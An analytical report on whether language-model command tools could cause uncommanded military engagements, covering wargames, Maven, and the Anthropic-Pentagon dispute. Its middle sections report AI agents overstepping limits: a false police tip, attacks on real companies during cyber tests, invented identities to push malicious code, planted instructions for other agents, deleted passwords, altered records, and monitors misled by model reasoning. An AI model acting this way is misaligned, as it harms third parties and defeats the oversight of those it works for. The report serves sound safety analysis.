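GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war. To imitate accidents and unauthorised actions, Payne's software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. It changed GPT-5.2's final nuclear warning in one game, and its expanded nuclear campaign in another, to all-out war. These changes, made by the software rather than the model, are the closest the study comes to uncommanded engagements.

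The "tactical use" column also needs careful reading, because it may include sides that fired nothing. Payne gives each action a value, up to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, and counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. A threat of strategic strikes has a value of 850, so a side that jumped straight to that threat would seem to count as having used tactical nuclear weapons.

Payne suggests that the models may refuse to concede because of their training, or because they reason that any concession would ruin a reputation. The game's design may also contribute, since every match ended with a winner and a player that wants to win has little reason to concede. No people played the same games, so nobody can say how much more often a human leader would have conceded. The effect of deadlines is also hard to interpret. They were built into particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that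 time pressure therefore can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the story.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is the best evidence that small changes in design can alter such results. It adds two simple, non-technical interventions to the design of an earlier wargame. Escalation fell substantially, and the paper concludes that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. That is reassuring if the people who write a tool's instructions know what they are doing, but a few sentences of different instructions may also make a model more likely to escalate.

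Nobody seems to have independently replicated Payne's games as of early December 2026. The games give a headquarters good reason not to let a model decide how far to escalate, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a tool told to summarise reports would do anything else.

### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude, its family of models, had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The account consists of examples, so it can't show how common such actions are.

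The most instructive case occurred on 18 July, when a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields empty.

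Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Read literally, none of those rules forbids sending an anonymous false tip. The case resembles a Patriot in automatic mode at least as much as an agent that ignores its orders, because somebody had let Claude choose its task within a list of prohibitions, and that list had a gap. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because anything its writers forgot would have stayed forbidden.

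### The cyber tests of 2026

More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused.

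Nine of those ten runs were of Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such runs out of 44 between them, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be nearly 7 per cent.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents had more freedom than ordinary users would give them. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. This explains part of the behaviour, but in other runs an agent overstepped the limits even with correct instructions.

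Anthropic found four similar incidents of its own, involving seven runs. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four of the seven runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but then treated it as part of the exercise. Military headquarters are familiar with this kind of error, in which someone applies a correct procedure to the wrong object.

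Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unambiguous.

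All of these agents were still trying to finish the job they had been given. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a different behavior, in which a model pursues its own motive against the user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. Anthropic has also observed this in simulated deployments, with examples including altered records and a hidden code change. In a command tool, the more likely danger is probably an agent that oversteps while trying to complete its assigned task, since this requires only a difficult task and a gap in the permissions.

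### Overreach on ordinary requests

Hacking tests invite aggressive behaviour, so it also helps to test what agents do when the request is harmless. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using about 7,500 runs with four commercial and open-source coding products. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of obvious rubbish, some project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the passwords.

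The researchers ran some scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. With that statement, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped. Without it, the rate was 17.1 per cent. The number of scenarios behind this comparison can be worked out from the reported p-value. The test considers only scenarios whose outcome changed between the versions and asks how likely it is that chance alone would push them all the same way. If 13 changed, the answer is

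$$2\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13}\approx 0.00024$$

which is the published figure, and 13 is 17.1 per cent of 76. The effect is convincing, but the perfect score rests on about 76 scenarios and would be compatible with a true rate of up to 4 per cent.

The product around the model made an even larger difference. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model inside it. In the three more permissive products, the rate ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in one product and 27.7 per cent in another. However, asking first relies on a person to spot overstepping, and judging by the experiments on supervisors, there is little reason to expect that person to catch everything.

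These rates do not describe everyday work. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that could distinguish a cautious agent from a reckless one, so every scenario contained a temptation. Two other benchmarks focus on particular temptations. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses harmless instructions that leave out how far the agent should go, so it must decide for itself. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the stated limits, so the agent should leave them unfinished. A staff officer could easily create the same situation by asking a planning tool for a strike option when no permitted unit is in range.

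### Why certification is difficult

A tester who tries a rule-based weapon twice on the same input should get the same result twice. A language model normally produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it draws one at random. An early difference of a few words can send a long task in another direction. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. (Differences between the runs' prompts may account for some of that variation.) If a tester tried a scenario five times with a model that oversteps at that rate, the probability of seeing nothing wrong would be

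$$(1-0.21)^5\approx 31\%$$

Bringing that below 5 per cent would take 13 runs for a single scenario. One of Anthropic's internal models broke off its attack once it identified its target as real, which looked like good judgment, but when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of overstepping at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one overstep is

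$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%$$

so a test made up of short tasks could give a very flattering picture of a tool that works unattended for hours.

The rate also varies with the wording of the prompt. In Claude Code, removing one block of text and changing nothing else raised it from zero to 17.1 per cent. If testers write careful prompts that state the limits, and officers in a hurry do not, the system will have been certified under different conditions from those in which it is used.

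Testers also cannot list all the inputs in advance. A failure rate cannot directly measure this gap, because it covers only the inputs that were tried. Anthropic's incidents are an example. Its checks before release had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, and they did not reveal misalignment as severe as what followed. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

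An opponent can also exploit how a model processes text. An officer's request and the intelligence reports attached to it reach the model as one body of text, and nothing in the model's structure guarantees that it will treat only the request as an order. A sentence planted in a captured document or an intercepted message may therefore work as an instruction. An enemy aircraft can fool a Patriot by imitating the flight path of something harmless, but it cannot give the Patriot a new task. In AISI's tests, one agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might carry them out. It also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This shows that text left by a stranger can redirect an agent, but not how often that happens. Qu and colleagues excluded planted instructions from their definition of overreach, so their rates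 do not measure this either.

Finally, copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same wrong company are an example, much like the two Patriot batteries that reported the same non-existent missile in 2003. Requiring a majority vote among three copies might therefore catch few errors, and their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy.

Even a separate monitor may not be independent enough of the model it checks. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them, like the model, to treat the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. It is probably safer for a monitor to judge the command an agent issues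 than the agent's explanation for it.

### The case that newer models keep to limits better

There is evidence of improvement. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The later models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a separate test, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning. The company has reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail.

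The 30 per cent figure may overstate the danger. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so those actions do not show that the models would harm real people.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), gives figures that support the same conclusion. In one set of coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring also found that the new model circumvented a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single outputs). Agents produce many outputs, so even a low rate can add up. If a headquarters makes 400 requests a day and each takes 25 completions, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one circumvention a day.

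The improvement has not been steady. Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on several of Anthropic's tests for recklessness and biased reasoning, and pre-release checks did not reveal how badly it could behave. A buyer can reasonably expect next year's average model to follow limits better than this year's, but that is not enough to approve a particular version, because it might be another outlier.

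### From open tests to a classified tool

None of these figures can be used as an error rate for a military tool. The agents in the tests could run commands, change files or reach the internet, often with safety filters disabled. A classified planning tool might have no outside connection and be permitted only to search reports, draw a map and save a draft. If its model tried to send a fire mission, it would get an error message. The wide gap between products in Qu and colleagues' results suggests that such restrictions can matter more than the choice of model, but nobody outside the programme can check which restrictions a classified tool has.

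The tested tasks also differed from military ones. A coding agent that deletes a password file and a planning tool that assigns a battery to a village have both gone beyond a request, but there is no reason to expect them to do so equally often. The military rate could be lower, because the functions are narrower and the users better trained, or higher, because orders are terse, time is short and an enemy may be writing some of the input. AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

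Outsiders also helped limit the damage. A volunteer rejected the malicious code in AISI's test, and unusual internet traffic alerted its security team. A classified network is closed to outsiders, so an unrequested step there might raise no alarm until somebody inside noticed it.

Military headquarters rehearse constantly, using exercise messages meant to resemble real ones. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation when it was not. Whether or not that belief drove its actions, a military tool that made the same mistake could treat a live situation as a drill. Its owners could test for this by giving it the same message many times, with and without an exercise marking, and comparing what it tries to do.

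## How language models are used in command systems today

American headquarters already plan real strikes with a command tool that contains a language model. The Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map, and a user can go from spotting a target to ordering a strike without leaving the program. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

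Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

### From sensor data to a strike order

The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished Palantir documents.

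Maven first gathers data, including drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.

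A user then selects a detected object as a target. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites Guardian reporting that Maven also recommends specific weapons based on stocks and past results against similar targets. It also uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The user chooses an option, orders the strike in the same program and watches the result on the sensor feeds.

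Before Maven, staff did this work on eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. This was slow and probably caused copying errors, but it also meant that a proposal could not become an order until a person had moved it from one system to the next. A single program requires a person to act at that point only if engineers design it to.

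### Where the language model comes in

Much of this process does not need an LLM. Computer vision finds the tank in the drone image, and ordinary software can rank aircraft by distance and fuel.

Maven's language models run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects other companies' models to Palantir's products. For the first months of 2026, the model was Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that LLMs help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. The Palantir documents describe tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants, and creating LLM-powered functions without writing code.

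In March 2026, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the West Point study of cadets, described Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. According to Kahn, Claude appeared only in tightly controlled parts of the classified network and had no connection to "effectors", so it could not send a command to a weapon. This is an informed outsider's unofficial account, as the department declined to discuss the specifics of its move away from Claude.

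| Step | Known part played by an LLM | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Analyses documents that users upload | Unpublished Palantir documents seen by CSIS |
| Detecting objects | None known; computer vision does this | Pentagon demonstrations |
| Finding patterns in detections | Compares thousands of detections over time | Batir, a named former official |
| Nominating and ranking targets | Unclear; Maven as a whole did this | The Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder with no named official |
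| Matching weapons to targets | None known; a ranking algorithm does this | Pentagon demonstrations |
| Developing courses of action | Suggests options | Batir; a Palantir demonstration from 2023 |
| Approving and ordering a strike | None known | Kahn, a named former official |

An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that LLMs in Maven make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official may be right, but nobody has published the measurements.

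### How much analysis the speed leaves

The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment found that a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the main targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has offered an explanation for the saving. Analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, this means that the 2003 cell did as much analysis as

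$$2{,}000 \times 0.03 = 60$$

people working on nothing else. If Maven automated all of the collecting and none of the analysis, the corps would still have needed 60 people, not 20. So either software has taken over part of the analysis too, or each target gets less of it. Cukor was speaking loosely, and a cell in an exercise may have fewer duties than one in a war, so these numbers can't show which it was. They do suggest that faster data collection is not the whole explanation.

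### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not explain the comparison. The first-day count is also a poor measure of a planning tool, because staff can prepare much of the target list before the war starts.

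The longer record is more informative. Stanley has credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If one officer spent half an hour checking each target, that would take

$$342 \times 0.5 = 171$$

hours of work a day, which 22 officers could do in eight-hour shifts. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that people approved targets carelessly. But the Pentagon has not published how many people were checking targets or how long they took, so the public cannot tell whether anyone spent half an hour on a target or half a minute.

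A named official, Stanley, has confirmed that Anthropic products were in use in the Iran operations in mid-March. Stanley said then it would take more than a month to begin replacing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If that estimate was right, and the 38 days ran from the start of the war, Claude was still available for the whole period.

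Claude's role is much less clear. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Computer vision and other algorithms in Maven could have done much of this, although headlines often credit Claude. Claude might have summarised the intelligence behind a target, put the list in order, or only answered analysts' questions. These uses carry different risks. An analyst can check a summary against the reports it came from, but an error in a ranking is harder to notice, and the ranking determines which targets people look at first.

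### The school in Minab

A missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian state media reported 165 dead, many of them children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. According to early reports, the school seemed to be close to a military barracks.

Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this one. The Pentagon had not released its findings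 by 26 November.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Suppose an old record still listed the school building as part of the barracks. Maven could then have displayed and ranked it as its engineers intended, and Palantir could fairly say the software had worked. An officer who took the ranking as proof that somebody had checked the building would have relied too much on AI. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to know when anyone last examined a recent image of the site, whether a language model wrote any part of the target file, and what the person who approved the strike saw.

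*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars into early American use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The findings cast some doubt on the hope that AI makes strikes safer for civilians, but they do not show that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. The investigation also concerns an earlier generation of tools than the one used in Iran.

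None of the accounts of Minab describes software launching the missile by itself, and no public evidence shows that Maven, Claude or any other language model has started an attack without an order. Because of secrecy, however, the public would probably never learn of an unrequested step that somebody caught in time. Kahn's description of the connections is better evidence that none has, because a model with no route to a weapon cannot fire one.

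### The official position and the March memo

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. In the same statement, he praised AI for doing in seconds work that once took hours or days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the remark about final decisions at the start of a report on other uses for such tools.

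These statements are compatible, but they leave out what the human does in the time that remains. Commanders make the final decision whether they study the evidence or press "approve" on a ranked list. In the experiments on supervisors, people missed many of the errors they had the information to catch.

Two days before Cooper's statement, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is formally approved and has its own place in the budget. Feinberg wanted to make "AI-enabled decisionmaking" the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services and allies. The department asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal 2027.

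The change could improve oversight as well as funding. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the memo promised rigorous testing standards and clear responsibility for performance. The memo also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office, while the Army was to manage the contracts. But outsiders may find it harder to follow the results. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November, after Stanley's office was rebranded on Trump's orders, experts urged the Pentagon to share more about the office's work, as it had in the past.

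### Plans for software that acts

CSET defines decision-support systems as software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". Most public accounts describe Maven's language models doing all of these except acting on information. The line between acting and the other functions is becoming less clear as Palantir adds tools for building agents.

In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield, received several courses of action, and used the same screen to move parts of the plan forward. The demonstration was marketing for a future product, so it is not evidence of what troops now use. By March 2026 the company was describing agents that analysed detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. A recommendation is still advice, but engineers could let such an agent carry out the step by changing little more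 than its permissions.

CSET finds that the hard part of extending these tools is usually getting the data, much of which sits in slide decks and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, gave Stanley's office the authority and the task of opening up such data. An agent can do little without it, but a programme that removes barriers to data quickly needs to keep permission to read a unit's ammunition records separate from permission to send that unit somewhere.

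Progress on everyday agents has been uneven. In July 2026 a Pentagon team taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for general office work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official complained in September that users still could not build agents there or connect the platform to an email inbox. With a paid Claude account at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Such frustration creates pressure to give agents wider access, much of which will be harmless.

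The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is a more direct route to machines that act. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, though the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

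The plans concern drones and other uncrewed systems, and Vincent's report does not mention language models. A drone can find and hit a target with computer vision alone. But a headquarters that directs thousands of drones will probably want software to turn a commander's instructions into tasks for each one, and language models are an obvious candidate. The command could then connect a language model to weapons without anyone planning to build an autonomous weapon around one.

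### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began.

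Pentagon officials objected to the prohibitions on practical grounds. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official saw a considerable grey area around both, and thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose. The Pentagon believed that the law, not a contractor, should set the limits.

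A contract that uses the Pentagon's definitions is as ambiguous as they are, and a model that refuses a task in the middle of a battle could also lead to deaths. But if the department had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, it would have given up little in the short term by accepting the limit. Anthropic's concern also had a technical basis. In its own tests later in the year, Claude attacked real companies that it treated as part of an exercise.

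On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department soon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws and got opposite results. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in late August a federal judge in California found the government's action to be "unlawful retaliation". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim".

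On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Any supplier that updates its model could stop it performing such tasks, deliberately or by accident.

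On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The press does not seem to have reported a decision by early December.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven had stopped using Claude "months ago" and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Palantir sells Maven, so his assessment is not neutral.

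Michael defends using several models on the grounds that the department should never again depend on one company. This is a sensible way to protect supply, but it makes the models harder to check. Kahn worried that during the switch from Claude, users would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Michael reported that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster, but he gave no error rates for any of the models.

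### What the software has permission to do

Whichever company supplies the model, the risk of an uncommanded engagement depends mainly on what other systems will accept from it.

A tool that can only write text cannot fire a weapon unless another program treats the text as an order. According to Kahn, Claude could only write text in March 2026.

Agents may well get early permission to task sensors or move units, which looks less dangerous than permission to fire. CSET's report examines how decision-support tools could speed up ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions. People would still exercise judgment in both, according to the report. An agent that could change the plans itself might send a drone away from a convoy to search a village, leaving the convoy's defenders unable to see who was approaching. It might also route a supply truck through an area where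 another unit had been told to expect only enemies. Either action could end in fratricide, even though neither is an engagement. An investigator who looked only at the weapon would miss the agent's role, because a soldier would have fired it on a proper order.

If a tool can send a firing order to a weapon, and the weapon accepts it without further approval, one unrequested step is enough to cause an uncommanded engagement. Maven's human users can already order a strike from the screen where they consult the AI, so it matters whose permissions an assistant has. An assistant that works through an officer's account might be able to do whatever the officer can, including order a strike. A separate account limited to reading and drafting would prevent that. Nobody seems to have published a description like Kahn's of the permissions that ChatGPT or Grok has in Maven.

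## What the shootdowns imply for language-model command tools

A language model that isn't connected to a weapon can still contribute to a wrongful engagement if it gives an officer false information, as the Patriot's display did in 2003. Air defence has decades of experience with such errors and with software that can fire weapons, so its accidents are the closest thing to a track record for command tools built on LLMs. Only some of those accidents closely resemble the ways an LLM tool could fail, and others have little in common with them.

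### Failure by failure

A false track and a false statement in a language model's summary are both hard to spot because they look like true ones. The soldiers who shot down the F/A-18 saw a missile symbol with a launch point and a predicted impact. A staff officer might read a false report that an enemy rocket battery has moved into a village, written as well as the correct sentences around it. Radar updates its tracks continually, and the Patriot's computer usually corrected a wrong label without help, but nothing corrects a sentence once an officer has pasted it into a briefing. If another model is later given that briefing, it can repeat the error, which then looks like confirmation from a second source.

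The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, and its crew presumably knew that. Stale information is harder to notice, because a command tool can describe a building from a three-year-old record in the same words it would use for an image taken this morning. The Gettysburg is the closer precedent, since its new watch did not know that the IFF data was unreliable. Displaying the date of each fact would help, as long as ordinary software copies the date from the record and the model does not write it.

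Giving an agent standing permissions is like switching a Patriot battery to automatic mode, because one decision covers many later actions. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who makes that switch as "trading control to the computer". The operator delegates only the defined job of shooting at certain kinds of missile, whereas permission to send messages on a fire-control network covers any message the agent composes. People can also forget what they have delegated. By Hawley's account, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready may have forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

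The Patriot displays its computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and a missile icon can look the same whether the evidence is strong or marginal. Text could express that difference, but a model may write that a vehicle "is" a launcher when the original report had "possibly", and a reader would have no reason to suspect the omission. *Machine Failing* quotes the Navy's review of a 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The review found that designers tend to add automation without considering operators who are used to older equipment. Officers used to reports written by people may similarly take confident wording as a sign that somebody checked the claim.

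On the Gettysburg, the order to cease fire was almost five minutes late. Stopping an order from a headquarters can be harder still, because several units may already have turned it into orders of their own. Suppose that five recipients each have a 95 per cent chance of getting a cancellation in time. The chance that all five get it is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

so nearly one time in four, somebody carries on. However, a planned strike may be hours away, whereas a missile in flight leaves only seconds.

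### Where the comparison fails

Investigators could read the Patriot's fixed rules and find the one that was too broad, but nobody can do this with an LLM. We can therefore learn more from the shootdowns about the arrangements for using a model than about the model itself, and the Patriot's fratricide rate cannot be used to estimate an LLM's error rate.

Planning staff also usually have more time. An officer with an hour can open the source reports, call the unit nearest the target or ask for a new image, none of which a Patriot crew could do in ten seconds. This is the best reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it depends on headquarters keeping the time for checking. CSET sees AI tools as an opportunity to revisit the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. Shortening the cycle by collecting data faster would do little to reduce safety, but shortening it by checking less would leave planners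 closer to the Patriot crew's position, with too little time to catch errors.

Most command tools do not fire weapons, so most of their errors result only in faulty text. This may change. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Pentagon contracts from June and July 2025 under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were to develop agentic systems for uses that include planning and targeting. However, these contracts do not show that anyone has connected an agent to a weapon.

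Command tools are more dangerous in one respect, because their users cannot query a school the way an air-defence crew can query an aircraft by IFF, even though IFF worked badly in 2003. After the invasion of Iraq, the Army was speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a system for identifying friendly forces, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Such systems help to prevent fratricide but do not show where civilians are.

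An article in Small Wars Journal argues that an AI error would also spread further, because every node running the same model would repeat it, whereas the 2003 failure was in a single battery's identification system. The article is right about shared models but overstates the contrast, because Patriot batteries shared software too. Maven has the same weakness on a much larger scale because so many people use it.

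### The case for more software

In several of these accidents, people had the right information and did not use it, which is a strong argument for giving them more software. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on a console in front of the officer who passed on the report that the aircraft was diving. A program that compared spoken reports with the radar could have flagged the mismatch within a second. Software could also have converted the time zones in the flight schedule and allowed for a late departure. On the Gettysburg, it could have warned the new watch about the faulty IFF and compared the flight plan with the jets that had landed.

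Language models are well suited to this work because much of the evidence is in logs, schedules and messages, which older programs cannot easily interpret. They also don't get tired at the end of a watch. If a cross-check would have saved the 290 people on Flight 655, then rejecting such tools for fear of automation bias can also lead to deaths.

Cross-checking does not help when the data is missing. The battery that shot down the Tornado had neither the Mode 1 codes nor the wider air picture, so a better program would have had little to compare. The one comparison that mattered is also clear only in hindsight. A program that checked everything aboard a warship might flag dozens of discrepancies on a busy night, most of them about late aircraft and outdated plans, and the crew could learn to ignore it. Hawley notes that the Patriot's developers kept looking for technical fixes for its wrong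 classifications, including more artificial intelligence, while the machine and its crew together remained unreliable. Marcus, in *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, argues that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military does empirical studies of collateral damage.

The argument is persuasive for software that can warn against an engagement but much less so for software that can start one, because a program that cannot fire could have made every check described above.

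### Safety rules for a tool that only advises

Directive 3000.09 may not apply to a planning tool that has no connection to a weapon, but the Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), could. The standard sets out how engineers should find and reduce hazards in any of the department's systems, including information systems. It defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional death", injury or damage. A strike on a friendly unit fits that definition whether or not the software behind it counts as a weapon.

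Engineers can use the failure records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. According to the standard, they cannot make such an estimate for a software function, so they consider how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. The standard defines five categories of control. The examples in the table do not come from the standard.

| Category | What the software controls | Example of a command tool |
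|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Sends a fire mission that a launcher carries out at once |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Hazardous equipment, with time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Sends a fire mission that a separate safety system can stop during a countdown |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Commands that somebody else must complete, or critical information, with several independent safeguards | Proposes a strike that an officer checks against separate evidence |
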